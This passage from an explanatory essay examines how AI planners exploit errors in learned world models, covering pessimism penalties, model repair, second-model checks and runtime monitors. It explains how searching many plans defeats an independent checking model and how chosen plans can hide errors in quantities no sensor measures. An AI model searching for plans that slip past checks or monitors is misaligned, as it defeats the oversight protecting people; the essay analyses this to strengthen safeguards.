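Exploitation isn't always severe. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual rewards for an AI that uses a learned model to swing a jointed pendulum upright. The differences were small in 30 test runs, probably because the AI planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. This was a single simple task, and the model may be less accurate elsewhere.

### Pessimism, repair and limits on search

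The usual remedy is to make the AI pessimistic where its model is uncertain. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes several versions. MOReL discourages the AI from choosing plans that enter uncertain regions, and MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward that grows with the uncertainty. If plan A has a predicted reward of 10 and a penalty of 4, and plan B has a predicted reward of 8 and a penalty of 1, the AI will choose B.

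As Bhamidipaty and colleagues note, pessimism limits how far the AI can explore and generalise. Pessimism also works only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the model is wrong. The five weather networks trained without any strong hurricanes all made the same mistake, so a penalty for disagreement between them would have been small.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to repair the model instead. They ask which of two imagined sequences of events is more physically realistic, not which is more successful, because people might prefer an agent that reaches its goal by cutting through a wall. They ask mostly about places where several copies of the model disagree. With 1,600 answers, the share of correct predictions in a 10-by-10 maze rose from 88 to 97 per cent, or to 93 per cent when they chose the places at random.

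In these experiments, a program that knew the true rules gave the answers, so the results don't show how well people would do. Learning a model from scratch this way took about a million answers to reach an accuracy that 1,000 ordinary examples could provide. People easily notice when an object passes through a wall, but they wouldn't notice that a simulated metal part had failed to creep (deform slowly under load). A search may need to exploit only one of the errors that remain.

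Developers can also limit the search, but in the table, cutting the number of plans from a million to 1,000 reduces the most favourable error by only a third. A better remedy is to check the chosen plan with a second model whose errors are independent. If the AI submits only its best plan, the second check will wrongly accept it about once in 740 times. But if the AI can test all million plans against both models, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one will pass both. The second model therefore protects people only while the AI can't use it to search for plans that pass, much as validation data lose their value once engineers use them to tune a model.

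### What a runtime monitor can add

Hatfield-Dodds is right that anyone who plans for a monitor doubts the guarantee. That doubt is about the world model, not the proof, so it is consistent to have both a guarantee and a monitor.

The monitor still needs sensors that measure the deviation and enough time for the fallback to work. A search makes the first condition harder to meet because it can favour plans whose errors lie in quantities nobody measures. If the AI has chosen a thin, hot part because the simulation ignores creep, the thermometer readings will still match the model's predictions.

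A loose bound also gives the monitor fewer violations to detect. If the world model allows people in a warehouse to run at up to 13 metres per second, someone sprinting at 8 doesn't contradict it. A tight bound can trigger too many alarms. In the system described in *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019), the calculated regions contained the car's actual path in about 92 to 99 per cent of the time steps checked. If a monitor made ten checks a second and triggered a fallback whenever the car left its region, even 99 per cent coverage would mean an interruption about every ten seconds. Engineers can widen the region or require several violations in a row, but the monitor will then take longer to detect a real fault.

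The fallback also has to suit the fault that triggered it. For the robotaxi, a monitor would have needed some sign that a person was under the car, and a response that kept the car still.
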